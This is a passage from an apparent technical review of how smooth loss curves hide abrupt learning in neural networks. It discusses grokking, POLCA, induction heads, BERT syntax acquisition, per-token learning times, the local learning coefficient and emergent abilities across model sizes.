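| Phase | Steps | Training loss | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Flat | Flat and high | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For 8,000 steps, the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat while the network gradually moved from memorised answers to the trigonometric algorithm. Test loss dropped only after the new mechanism had formed. Nanda and colleagues attribute the drop to weight decay, a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The trigonometric algorithm needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay removes the memorised answers, which had been causing errors on new questions. This reverses the pattern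 of staggered changes, because test loss drops suddenly while the mechanism forms gradually.

Some changes inside the network were sudden, however. Nanda and colleagues also found that the concentration of the weights on a few frequencies rose sharply during cleanup. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) reports fuzzy, partial versions of the final activity patterns well before the jump, but also cites studies in which the effective number of dimensions in a network's activity fell sharply around the same time as the jump. A metric of a network's internals is still a summary statistic, and a researcher who plotted only the concentration of the weights might have concluded that the mechanism appeared suddenly.

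When Nanda and colleagues repeated the run with four other random seeds, every network learned the same algorithm, but with three or four key frequencies that differed from seed to seed. Restricted loss therefore has to be defined separately for each network. All five runs finished memorising by about step 1,400, but their test losses dropped at different times. Averaging the five test curves would make the drop look more gradual than it was in any single run.

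Progress measures of this kind are also retrospective. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that researchers usually derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues describe a version that doesn't require knowing the key frequencies in advance. It calculates the excluded loss for each of the 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. But researchers still have to know that the network will use frequencies. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures are specific to this task and cannot predict when the jump will come.

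Grokking also depends on the training conditions. The network generalised immediately when the training set contained 60% or more of the possible questions, and it never generalised without weight decay or another form of regularisation. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One theory, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* attributes to Varma and colleagues, is that a memorising circuit competes with a generalising one that uses its weights more efficiently. This theory correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) argues that existing theories neglect how a transformer distributes its attention over the parts of its input. The order of events in Nanda and colleagues' runs does not depend on which explanation is right.

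A similar order appears in a factual task. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) trained transformers on two-step questions, such as where the author of a certain book was born. The answer depends on a "bridge" entity that the question does not name, here the author. The researchers decoded the networks' intermediate layers and found that the path through the bridge entity formed early in training. The later grokking phase gradually brought more facts into that path. This is weaker evidence than the modular addition result, since a network can represent the bridge entity in an intermediate layer without using it to answer.

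### Learning on a loss plateau

In Nanda and colleagues' work, the training loss was already close to zero during circuit formation, so it had little room to fall. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) asked in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* whether a network could also learn while its training loss stayed nearly level well above zero.

This is possible because accuracy, unlike the loss, doesn't depend on how confident the network is. With 31 possible answers, a network that gives them all equal probability has a loss of ln 31, or about 3.43. A network can get every training question right at any loss between 0 and 3.43, as long as it gives each correct answer a higher probability than any other answer.

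Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained 20 networks, each with one hidden layer of 512 units, on addition modulo 31. Before the runs, they chose to examine steps 4,500 to 12,000. In every run, the highest training loss in that stretch was less than 8% above the lowest, and the network got every training question right throughout. Over the same stretch, accuracy on new questions rose from zero to above 90%.

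The hidden layer changed too. The share of its variation that depended only on the sum a + b rose from about 0.02 to 0.12. Even an idealised solution that separates right answers from wrong ones as widely as possible has a share of only 0.4, so the rise is larger than it may seem.

They also fitted a new output layer to the hidden layer's activity at each point, using only the training questions and leaving the original network unchanged. With the new output layer, the network reached 90% accuracy on new questions more than 3,000 steps earlier than it did with its own. The hidden layer was therefore useful for new questions long before the training loss or the network's own answers showed it.

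The training rule was unusual and probably made this result easier to obtain. Apart from weight decay, each update had a fixed length however small the gradient was, so the weights could keep moving when the loss was almost flat. The experiment shows that learning can continue on a plateau, but not how often this happens under ordinary training rules. In a one-block transformer trained in much the same way, the training loss even rose while accuracy on new questions approached 100%.

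### Images with opposing signals

In an appendix, Nanda and colleagues describe a network that learned five-digit addition from new random sums at every step. The loss on each of the six output digits dropped abruptly at a different time, and most of these drops appeared as small bumps in the mean loss. One digit's drop, around step 270, wasn't visible in the mean because it overlapped with the end of an earlier drop.

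In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2023) found cases in which the loss on one group of examples rises as the loss on another falls. They trained ResNet-18, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes. Many pictures of planes have a bright blue background, but so do some pictures of birds and other things. If a training step strengthens the link between blue sky and "plane", the loss falls on planes in the sky and rises on everything else in the sky.

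The arithmetic of this cancellation is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let x measure how far the weights have moved in the direction that strengthens the link, starting from the point where the two groups balance. Near that point, the two losses are roughly

planes with sky: ℓ − gx + (λ/2)x²

other images with sky: ℓ + gx + (λ/2)x²

where g is the slope and λ is the curvature, or how sharply the loss bends. The slopes cancel in the mean, which is ℓ + (λ/2)x². If g = 10, λ = 2 and x = 0.1, the first loss falls by 0.99 and the second rises by 1.01, but their mean rises by only 0.01.

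The same formula explains why the losses start to oscillate. Each step of gradient descent moves the weights down the slope of the mean loss in proportion to the learning rate η, which changes x to (1 − ηλ)x. When ηλ is greater than 2, each step overshoots the balance point and lands further away on the other side. If ηλ = 2.1, for example, x changes sign and its magnitude grows by 10% at every step. The curvature λ tends to increase during training until it reaches this threshold, 2/η, and training is then said to be at the edge of stability.

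Rosenfeld and Risteski observed this pattern in the trained network. The losses on opposing groups swung in opposite directions by growing amounts, while the overall loss barely changed until the swings became large enough to make it spike. The swings had little effect on the overall loss partly because each plotted group had only 20 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. A rise of 5 in the loss on 20 images adds only 0.002 to the overall mean. But smaller oscillations seem to affect the whole dataset, since the loss rose on about half of the training images at every step.

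Rosenfeld and Risteski chose the groups by tracking the loss on every training image, picking out the images whose loss rose or fell most in one step, and sorting them by eye. This method guarantees that some losses in the sample rise while others fall during that step. The more informative findings are that the images in a group share a recognisable feature and that their losses keep alternating for many steps, since the selection guarantees neither. The researchers admit that the groupings are not totally objective, and they show unsorted samples from three kinds of network so that readers can judge for themselves.

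The researchers also ran two tests that did not depend on this sorting. When they gave the network a plain block of sky colour, its predicted class probabilities oscillated, as their explanation requires. They then trained another network with a very small learning rate, which prevents the overshooting. This network's response to opposing features kept growing, whereas with ordinary gradient descent the response slowly shrank once the oscillations had begun. These results support their account of the mechanism, but the researchers only conjecture that opposing signals directly cause the edge of stability.

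Most of these experiments calculated each step from the whole training set, which is rare in practice. With the usual small random batches, opposing groups still swung strongly, more than random groups of the same size, but they did not alternate at every step or always move in opposite directions. The researchers found similar pairs in text, where either "the" or a new line may follow a colon.

### Splitting the loss by direction

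Following each example separately doesn't solve the problem of tokens that depend on several skills, which Michaud and colleagues encountered in language models. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra address this with POLCA (Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation), a method that splits each token's loss change by direction in parameter space.

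Kangaslahti and colleagues first chose the directions using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its leading eigenvectors are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. At regular intervals during training, they calculated the leading eigenvector after removing the directions they had already chosen. This produced a basis of directions at right angles to one another. They discarded any direction along which the average loss rose over the whole run, because directions of high curvature often reflect the kind of oscillation that Rosenfeld and Risteski described.

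POLCA then measures how much each direction contributed to the change in a token's loss between two checkpoints. For token x and direction b, the main part is

(slope of x's loss along b) × (distance the weights moved along b).

If a token's slope is −2 and the weights move 0.1, the contribution is −0.2. For a token with a slope of +2, the same movement contributes +0.2, and the two cancel in an average.

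This calculation assumes the loss changes linearly between the checkpoints, which may be inaccurate in directions chosen for their high curvature. POLCA therefore adds a second-order term, half the curvature times the square of the distance. Calculating the curvature for every token would take too much computation, so the method scales the curvature for the whole dataset by how much the token's slope changed compared with the average slope.

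Adding up the contributions over time gives one curve for each token in each direction. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then groups tokens whose curves have similar shapes and sets aside those that fit no group. It clusters each direction separately, so a token that depends on several skills can belong to several groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues tested the method on a transformer with about 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. For every output digit, they knew its position and whether it needed a carry. In 358 + 267 = 625, for instance, the tens and hundreds digits need one. Clustering the ordinary loss curves largely separated the digits by position but did not separate out the carries. The table gives the share of carry cases in the best cluster from each method, and the percentage of clusters in which the main change came after step 1,000, by which time the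 mean loss had levelled off.

| Curves used for clustering | Highest share of carries | Clusters with a hidden abrupt change |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0% |
| Loss change assigned to individual weights | 0.792 | 1.9% |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 3.1% |
| POLCA without the second-order term | 0.948 | 30.7% |
| POLCA | 0.973 | 35.5% |

The result for ordinary loss is close to chance. With random digits, a carry goes into the tens column 45% of the time and into the hundreds column 49.5% of the time, so a cluster of tens and hundreds digits chosen without regard to carries would be nearly half carries. POLCA's best cluster was almost entirely carries, although it missed about a quarter of the carry cases. The second-order term made only a small difference.

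The same team then trained a 40-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and found clusters with recognisable grammar. One contained "to" and "from" when they came after the first clause of a sentence. Another contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Ada Lovelace, an English mathematician". Along the same direction, the curve for similar-looking phrases that did not rename a noun, such as items in a list, moved the opposite way. The ordinary loss curves of these clusters were smooth, and clustering tokens by ordinary loss revealed abrupt changes only very early in training.

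### How much the POLCA results establish

The carry result depends little on the Hessian. With random directions, the best cluster still had 90.2% carries, so most of the improvement over ordinary loss came from splitting the loss by direction, whichever directions were used. But random directions cut the share of clusters with hidden abrupt changes from 35.5% to 3.1%, so the number of such changes a researcher finds depends heavily on the choice of basis. Kangaslahti and colleagues tried several other bases and kept the Hessian because it performed best on the arithmetic task. They regard the ideal basis as an open question.

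The criterion for an abrupt change is also lenient. For each curve, it picks the moment when the change over the next 100 steps most exceeds the change over the previous 100. A cluster counts as having a hidden change if the average of its curves' moments falls after step 1,000. But even a nearly smooth curve has such a moment, and the formula sets no minimum size for the change. The 35.5% figure is therefore better evidence that many curves bend most sharply late in training than that the network acquired many skills suddenly.

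The best-cluster scores also somewhat favour POLCA. Ordinary loss gives one set of clusters, while POLCA gives one for each of up to 50 directions, and the reported score is the highest from any set. The researchers also chose the clustering settings that worked best on the arithmetic task. These advantages cannot explain the whole gap, because assigning loss changes to 50 individual weights instead gave a similar number of attempts, but the best score was only 0.792.

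The method also leaves out many tokens. Before clustering, Kangaslahti and colleagues removed every token whose loss had risen along a given direction. On average, this excluded about 2,361 of 5,000 tokens per direction in the arithmetic model and about 6,656 of 12,600 in the English one, and HDBSCAN then excluded more as outliers. The clusters therefore describe only tokens whose loss did not rise along that direction. The filter also removes many of the opposing changes needed to measure how much cancellation took place.

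English has no equivalent of the carry rule to check the clusters against. The researchers first labelled the clusters with a program that tags parts of speech, looking at each token and the three before it. Of the 26 directions that remained after filtering, 22 had at least one cluster that the program could describe with at most two tags. The researchers then refined the labels by hand after reading the ten examples nearest the centre of each cluster. People are good at finding a theme in ten similar phrases, so the labels would be more convincing if readers could use them to sort new examples without knowing which cluster each came from.

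Even with perfect labels, the meaning of the POLCA curves would be uncertain. Each curve records the part of a token's loss change that the calculation assigns to one direction, and the network's actual loss on that token may never drop suddenly. Any smooth curve can be written as a sudden drop plus a remainder, so abrupt components in a decomposition do not by themselves show that learning was abrupt. POLCA is less arbitrary than that example suggests, because it uses the same directions for every token and the arithmetic clusters match a skill defined in advance. A more direct test would be to undo the movement along the "carry" direction in the trained network and check whether it then fails specifically on carries.

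The models are also tiny by current standards. POLCA needs eigenvectors of the Hessian and closely spaced checkpoints, both of which require far more computing resources as models grow. Kangaslahti and colleagues suggest using a basis that is easier to compute for larger models, since the carry clusters changed little when they altered the directions. But random directions, the easiest option to compute among those they tested, were the ones that missed nearly all the late changes.

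## Observations of language models during training

Some structures form so reliably in language models trained on ordinary text that researchers can look for them specifically. They save checkpoints during training, measure a known structure at each one, and compare its growth with the loss curve. This method works on much larger networks than a full analysis of the weights does, but it can only find structures that have already been described.

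### Induction heads

A transformer moves information between tokens through attention heads. For each token, a head assigns weights to the other tokens it can access and brings in more information from those with higher weights. An induction head uses these weights to continue a repeated pattern. If an article mentions "Inspector Maloney" and the word "Inspector" appears again later, the head raises the probability of "Maloney".

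This takes two heads in different layers. A head in an earlier layer adds a copy of the preceding token to each token's internal record, so the record for "Maloney" includes "Inspector". The induction head, in a later layer, attends to a record whose preceding token matches the current one and makes the model more likely to predict that record's token next. The rule is the same for all tokens, so it works even on pairs that never appeared together in training.

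*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) tracked induction heads during the training of 34 transformers. The researchers identified these heads by giving each model a repeated sequence of random tokens, which memorised phrases could not help it predict. They counted a head as an induction head if it attended to the token that came after the previous occurrence of the current token and raised the probability of the attended token.

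They also measured in-context learning, meaning how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. Their score is

(mean loss on the 500th token) − (mean loss on the 50th token).

The score is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, so a more negative score means the model gains more from the extra context. Mean loss over all positions does not measure this gain. A model with a loss of 3.5 at both the 50th and 500th tokens has the same average over the two as a model with 3.7 at the 50th and 3.3 at the 500th, but their scores are 0 and −0.4.

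In models with more than one layer, the score fell sharply early in training, while induction heads were forming. The models acquired most of their in-context learning ability during this period, but the training loss had only a small bump. The bump was presumably visible only because copying helps predict many tokens, as do the first few skills in the quantization model.

Olsson and colleagues looked beyond mean loss by recording each checkpoint's loss on the same 10,000 tokens, each from a different text. They plotted the checkpoints along the two combinations of these losses that varied most between checkpoints. Two checkpoints with equal mean loss can lie far apart on this plot if they have low loss on different tokens.

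The fact that induction heads form at the same time as in-context learning improves does not show that they cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture in ways that changed whether and when induction heads could form, and the improvement changed to match. In small models, they also removed heads one at a time, and removing induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning. They consider the causal evidence strong for small models that consist only of attention layers. For large models, the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was mainly correlational, so another structure that formed at the same time could be responsible.

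The in-context learning score is an average over every kind of text, and Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that it does not isolate specific behaviours. A fall in the score could come from better predictions late in the text or worse ones near the start.

### Syntax in BERT

BERT, a 2018 language model, learns by filling in hidden words using the text on both sides. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained BERT models from scratch and tracked two measures of grammar.

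Chen and colleagues' measure of the model's internals was how often they could identify a word's grammatical partner from the attention weights alone. In "the old dog barked", for example, the partner of "old" is "dog", the word it modifies. Earlier research had found BERT heads that attend mainly to such partners. Their measure of behaviour was accuracy on BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical detail. A model is right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence, so guessing would score 50%.

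The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. The attention structure rose abruptly at the start of this drop and then levelled off. The grammar score began to rise sharply later, while the loss was still falling fast. Anyone watching only the loss would have seen one change instead of two. The order was the same with all three random seeds. Both rises stayed abrupt when the researchers replaced accuracy with continuous scores, and when they measured progress by how far the weights had moved instead of by counting steps.

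This order suggests that the attention structure makes the grammatical ability possible. But a comparison of 25 publicly released BERT models, trained with different seeds, pointed the other way, because the models with more of the structure did not have better grammar scores or lower losses. Chen and colleagues therefore intervened during training by adding a term to the loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × (attention between grammatically linked words).

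A positive λ suppresses the structure and a negative λ promotes it. The table gives averages over three seeds after 100,000 steps.

| Training | Prediction loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.77 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Structure promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Structure suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

Permanent suppression lowered the grammar score by seven points and removed its abrupt rise. Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for handling complex grammar. This conclusion is a little strong, since 67% is still well above guessing, and they accept that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of what it needs. The penalty may also do harm simply because a word's grammatical partner is often close to it, and nearby words help with many predictions that have nothing to do with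 grammar.

Loss predicted grammar scores poorly in these experiments. The models with the structure promoted had by far the highest loss but the same grammar score as the normal models. After 300,000 steps, the models with the structure suppressed had reached a loss of 1.76, almost exactly the normal models' loss at 100,000 steps. But they scored 62% on grammar, compared with 74% for the normal models at 100,000 steps. With only three seeds, the 12-point gap is about twice its standard error, so its size is uncertain.

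The suppressed models' loss began to fall early, at around step 6,000, and declined gradually, without normal BERT's steep drop. Chen and colleagues tested these models on text fragments of different lengths, hiding one token in each and recording the probability the model gave that token. Performance jumped at a different time for each length, starting with the longest fragments, while the loss on ordinary validation text stayed smooth.

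In normal BERT, the jumps for fragments of all lengths happened at about the same time, during the steep drop in loss, although the saved checkpoints were too far apart to rule out short gaps between the jumps. This is the pattern expected from the arithmetic of staggered changes, but the comparison is only suggestive. The validation passages are much longer than the fragments in this test, so the fragment curves are not components of the validation average.

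An engineer who relied on a smooth loss curve could miss a transition and change a training setting at a bad moment. When Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty in the middle of the suppressed model's early transition, the final models were worse on every measure than when they lifted it before or after the transition.

### A learning time for every token

In *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) followed the loss on individual tokens in fixed passages of validation text, without choosing a structure to look for in advance. They claim that each token's loss has one main drop, and that the power law in the mean loss comes from when those drops occur.

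They fitted an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to every token. Let a be the position along the horizontal axis, such as the training step. The fitted loss for token i is

ℓᵢ(a) ≈ bᵢ + Δᵢ × [1 − σ(sᵢ(a − τᵢ))],  where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The loss starts near bᵢ + Δᵢ and ends near bᵢ, so Δᵢ is the size of the drop. The learning time τᵢ is when half of the drop has happened. The sharpness sᵢ determines how long the drop takes, and the middle 80% spans about 4.4/sᵢ. The loss on some tokens rises during training, so the fit allows negative Δᵢ.

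The rate at which a token's loss falls is a single hump centred on its learning time, which Wang and colleagues call a learning pulse. They shifted all the pulses to a common centre and averaged them to get a shared pulse g. They also recorded the distribution p of learning times. If every token has roughly the same pulse, the rate at which the mean loss L falls is

−L′(a) ≈ ∫ p(τ) g(a − τ) dτ.

This operation is a convolution, which places a copy of the pulse at every learning time, weights it by the share of tokens learned then, and adds up the copies. Suppose the pulse spreads a drop of 1 over three checkpoints, as 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. If 40%, 20% and 10% of tokens have their learning times at three successive checkpoints, those tokens lower the mean at the middle one by

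0.25 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.225.

When the pulses are narrow, the curve's overall shape depends almost entirely on p. If p(τ) falls as τ^(−(α + 1)), the loss still to be removed falls as a^(−α). The quantization model's power law comes from the same sum over what has not yet been learned, except that here the sum is over measured tokens instead of assumed skills.

Wang and colleagues tested the formula in more than 110 training runs. To test it across training steps, they trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens of text. For dataset size, they trained a 290-million-parameter model 50 times on between 1 and 35 billion tokens. For model size, they trained 60 models of roughly 400 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens each, so they did not train the largest models on the largest dataset.

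In all three cases, many tokens were learned early and a long tail was learned later, with learning times approximately following a power law. The convolution closely matched the measured rate of improvement. When Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis on a 19-million-parameter model with various datasets and ways of splitting text into tokens, the convolution accounted for between 95.5% and 98.8% of the variation in that rate.

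The learning times also agree with properties that the researchers measured separately. The models learned common tokens before rare ones, and tokens they could predict from a few preceding words before those that needed a long passage. They learned books, papers and general web text early, and reasoning and code late. These patterns would be unlikely if the fits mostly reflected noise. In examples from three runs with different random seeds, the same token's loss also fell at about the same time in each run. This partly addresses a concern about the earlier token curves from Michaud and colleagues, who had only one seed for each model size.

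To control difficulty directly, the researchers trained a small transformer on an artificial task with arithmetic expressions of ten lengths, where longer expressions need more operations. When every length was equally common, the mean loss fell almost in a straight line instead of as a power law, although the losses on single answers still dropped abruptly. The mix of difficulties can therefore change the shape of the average curve.

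### Speeding up training

Wang and colleagues then used the learning times to choose training data. They trained a 290-million-parameter model once, estimated the learning times of a billion tokens, and ranked passages by the share of their tokens learned between steps 2,000 and 3,800. They then restarted training from step 2,000, giving the highest-ranked passages more weight and the lowest-ranked ones less. Validation loss fell 11% faster than with the original mix.

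Results on the arithmetic task suggest why this works. Extra practice helped most on examples that the model was about to learn, and the most useful examples to add became harder as training went on. The extra practice made losses drop earlier but no more steeply. Examples that were still too hard for the model contributed so little that replacing some of their answers with wrong ones hardly affected progress over the next 10,000 steps.

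However, the 11% gain does not depend on sigmoids. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues predicted each passage's future loss with a power law, adjusted the data mix throughout training, and got a speed-up of about 12%. A passage contains many tokens, so its loss can fall gradually even if the loss on each token drops abruptly. But because a method that doesn't assume abrupt drops worked about as well, the gain is evidence that timing matters, not that each token is learned in one step.

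### One drop per token or several

A single sigmoid can describe only one main change. If a token's loss falls twice, the fitted curve must either stretch one drop across both or match the larger one. Wang and colleagues say they use the sigmoid as a simple way to extract the dominant event and do not claim that it describes the exact dynamics. They do not compare it with a curve that has two or three drops or one that declines gradually.

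Michaud and colleagues had found that most tokens improved at several model sizes. This may be partly compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because the two studies covered such different ranges of model size. The Pythia models that Michaud and colleagues used differed in size by a factor of more than 300, and Wang and colleagues' models by a factor of about 15. A token whose loss drops three times over the wider range might drop only once over the narrower one. But Michaud and colleagues had only seven points per token, and with so few, noise can easily make one drop look like several.

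The close match between the reconstruction and the measured curve is weaker evidence than it looks. If each fitted curve stays close to its token's loss, the average of the fits must stay close to the average loss, so any sufficiently flexible family of curves would produce a close match.

The fitting method also produces part of the similarity between the pulses. All sigmoids have a symmetrical pulse with a single hump, so pulses that come from the fits can differ only in height and width. Wang and colleagues report a cosine similarity (where 1 means identical shape) of at least 0.999 between the average pulse for each type of text and the overall average. But two bell curves with the same centre score about 0.96 even when one is 50% wider than the other. Using the raw losses would not entirely solve the problem, because aligning noisy curves at their steepest points tends to produce a step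 in the average even if the underlying decline is gradual.

The researchers have released a million token curves, which anyone could use for a fairer comparison. It would fit a single drop, several drops and a gradual decline to part of each curve, and test which best predicts the remaining checkpoints. A stricter test would predict the same token's curve in a run with another seed, since a false step caused by noise would not recur there. A further check would apply the same analysis to artificial curves that decline gradually, with realistic noise added. If the convolution reproduced their mean equally well, its success on real data would not be evidence of abrupt learning.

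For model size, the comparison would need several seeds at each size and a range of sizes as wide as Pythia's. If single drops predicted best, the finding that most tokens improve at several sizes would look like an effect of noise and sparse data. If several drops predicted best, that would support Michaud and colleagues' idea that most tokens depend on more than one skill. If gradual decline predicted best, that would count against both accounts, although tokens would still differ greatly in when most of their improvement happens.

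### The local learning coefficient

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, looked for stages in training using the local learning coefficient, which is not a measure of performance. The loss landscape is the loss at every possible setting of the weights. The training curve records only the loss at the network's current weights, while the local learning coefficient describes the landscape around them, in particular how freely the weights could change without raising the loss. A landscape is degenerate if some changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged.

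Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near a local minimum whose loss is within ε of the loss at that minimum. As ε approaches zero, V(ε) shrinks in proportion to ε^λ, apart from a possible logarithmic factor. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

| Loss near the minimum | λ | Shrinkage of the low-loss area when ε becomes 10,000 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 10,000 times |
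| x² + y⁴ | 3/4 | 1,000 times |
| x² | 1/2 | 100 times |

In the last row, y has no effect on the loss, so the landscape is the most degenerate and λ is lowest. POLCA uses the Hessian, the matrix of curvatures, which is the same for the last two rows at the minimum because y⁴ has no curvature there.

The reason to expect stages comes from Bayesian statistics, in which one spreads probability over all weight settings instead of training a single network. For n examples, the neighbourhood with the most probability is roughly the one with the lowest value of

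n × (loss) + λ × ln n.

Suppose neighbourhood A has a loss 0.01 higher than B's and a coefficient 10 lower. A holds most of the probability until the number of examples, n, reaches about 9,100, where 0.01 × n equals 10 × ln n. Most of the probability then moves quickly to B, so the loss falls and the coefficient rises. Ordinary training follows different rules, and Hoogland and colleagues use this result only as an analogy.

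No one can calculate the exact coefficient for a real transformer, so they estimated it by sampling weight settings near each checkpoint:

estimate = nβ × (mean loss at the sampled settings − loss at the checkpoint),

where β controls how readily the sampling accepts higher losses. They divided training into stages wherever a smoothed plot of this estimate levelled off.

The local learning coefficient divided the training of a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters into five stages. The model learned which tokens tend to follow which in the first stage and common longer phrases in the second. Heads that copy the previous token formed in the third stage, and induction heads formed in the fourth, when the in-context learning score also fell. The coefficient thus separated two steps in the formation of the circuit that Olsson and colleagues had described. Runs with other random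 seeds had similar stages. In a smaller transformer that Hoogland and colleagues trained on regression problems, the coefficient showed clear stage boundaries that statistics from the Hessian did not.

This is useful evidence, but the comparison was not blind. Hoogland and colleagues found the boundaries first and then searched for changes inside the model that matched them, using measures chosen for that model. A network in training is always changing, so such a search will often find a match. The boundaries also depend on the amount of smoothing and on how flat a stretch must be to count as level. The theory defines the coefficient only at a minimum of the loss, which a network mid-training has not reached, though the estimates were stable in practice.

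The local learning coefficient is also a single number, estimated from mean losses. If one part of the network becomes more complex and raises the coefficient by 5 while another becomes simpler and lowers it by 5, the coefficient stays level. By Hoogland and colleagues' rule, that would look like a pause between stages. In 2024, George Wang and others introduced a refined version that can be measured for one attention head at a time or on a particular kind of text. These measurements are more informative, but each is still a summary.

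### Do abilities start to cooperate at a certain size?

*Lying Is Just a Phase* (Amin, May 2026) compares models of different sizes instead of checkpoints from one run. It reports that reasoning and truthfulness trade off in small language models but improve together in large ones, and that the loss does not reveal this change. Amin measures reasoning with HellaSwag, which asks a model to pick the most plausible continuation of a passage, and truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

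The main evidence comes from eight Pythia models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Across them, the two scores have a correlation of −0.989. Amin also defines a "coupling" between neighbouring sizes:

coupling = (change in TruthfulQA score) / (change in HellaSwag score).

This changes from negative to positive at an estimated 3.5 billion parameters. Meanwhile, the loss of the same eight models follows a power law with deviations of only 0.8%.

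The correlation does not support a transition. It covers all eight models, including the two larger than 3.5 billion parameters. If truthfulness had recovered strongly in those two, the correlation could hardly be so close to −1. Three other model families, BLOOM, Cerebras and GPT-Neo, have whole-family correlations of about −0.98, even though Amin places their transitions below 2 billion parameters.

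The position of the transition is also very uncertain. Only one step between neighbouring Pythia models, from 6.9 to 12 billion parameters, lies entirely above the estimated transition point. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.9 to 13.4 billion parameters. Its upper end is beyond the largest Pythia model, so the data are consistent with Pythia never making the transition.

The strength of the correlation is also less impressive than it seems. HellaSwag scores rise with model size while TruthfulQA scores at first fall, and any two quantities that move steadily in opposite directions will have a correlation near −1. Amin's permutation test, which shuffles the scores among the models, gives a probability of 0.00004 that such a strong correlation would arise by chance. With eight models there are 40,320 possible orders, so this is close to the smallest value the test can produce. But the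 test only rules out that the scores are unrelated, and they can be related simply because both depend on model size.

The formula for coupling also undermines the claim that no single benchmark would reveal the transition. As long as HellaSwag scores keep rising, the coupling is negative when TruthfulQA scores fall and positive when they rise. The "transition" is therefore the point at which TruthfulQA scores stop falling and start rising, which a plot of TruthfulQA scores alone would show. Amin acknowledges that other researchers had documented this U-shape in 2023. The U-shape also explains why, in Amin's results, the competition appears in pairs of benchmarks that include TruthfulQA and almost never in other pairs.

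Amin also argues that the competition disappears when both scores are divided by model width. But benchmark scores have an upper limit, while width grows tenfold across the Pythia family, so the division makes both scores shrink together and can create a positive correlation where none existed. Amin admits this risk and offers measurements of the models' internals as separate evidence.

Amin extends the analysis to 63 models from 16 families, which makes it a broader check than the Pythia result but not an independent replication. The estimated transition varies about sixtyfold between families. For families with no change of sign, such as Phi and Qwen3, Amin infers that better training data moved the transition below the smallest model tested. This inference makes the hypothesis difficult to refute.

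Amin describes results from OLMo, a model family built by the research institute AI2, as independent confirmation. Between the 1-billion and 7-billion-parameter models, the HellaSwag score rose by 13.9 points while TruthfulQA stayed at 31.1%, so the coupling was zero. However, this is one comparison between two models, and Amin also used OLMo's scores to calibrate the formula that predicts the boundary. A fairer test would fix the predicted boundary in advance, use several seeds at each size, and add other measures of truthfulness.

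## Comparisons across model sizes

Amin compared separately trained models of different sizes, and most evidence about scale comes from such comparisons. Researchers test each finished model and plot its score against its number of parameters or its training compute. They measure compute in FLOPs, the number of arithmetic operations in training, which is roughly six times the product of the number of parameters and the number of training tokens.

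Unlike a training curve, a plot of score against model size shows a different network at each point, and the networks may differ in more than size. DeepMind's Chinchilla has a quarter as many parameters as the company's Gopher, but took about as much compute to train. Most sizes are trained only once, so most points depend partly on a single random seed. The points can also be far apart. Google's PaLM came in versions with 62 billion and 540 billion parameters, and the larger one took about ten times as much compute. If the smaller version scores at chance and the larger one well above it, those two points cannot show whether scores would rise steadily at the sizes in between. Each score is also usually an average over hundreds or thousands of questions.

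### Emergent abilities

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collected dozens of cases in which scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it.

On arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, GPT-3's scores stayed close to zero over several orders of magnitude of compute, then jumped at 13 billion parameters. Scores for LaMDA, a Google model, jumped at 68 billion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, versions of GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla with up to about 10 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while versions with 70 to 280 billion did much better. If abilities really appear this suddenly, tests on small models can't predict what larger ones will be able to do.

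The model size needed to beat chance on a task can vary between model families. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while LaMDA with 137 billion and GPT-3 with 175 billion did not. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data or differences in architecture could explain this.

### The exact-match example

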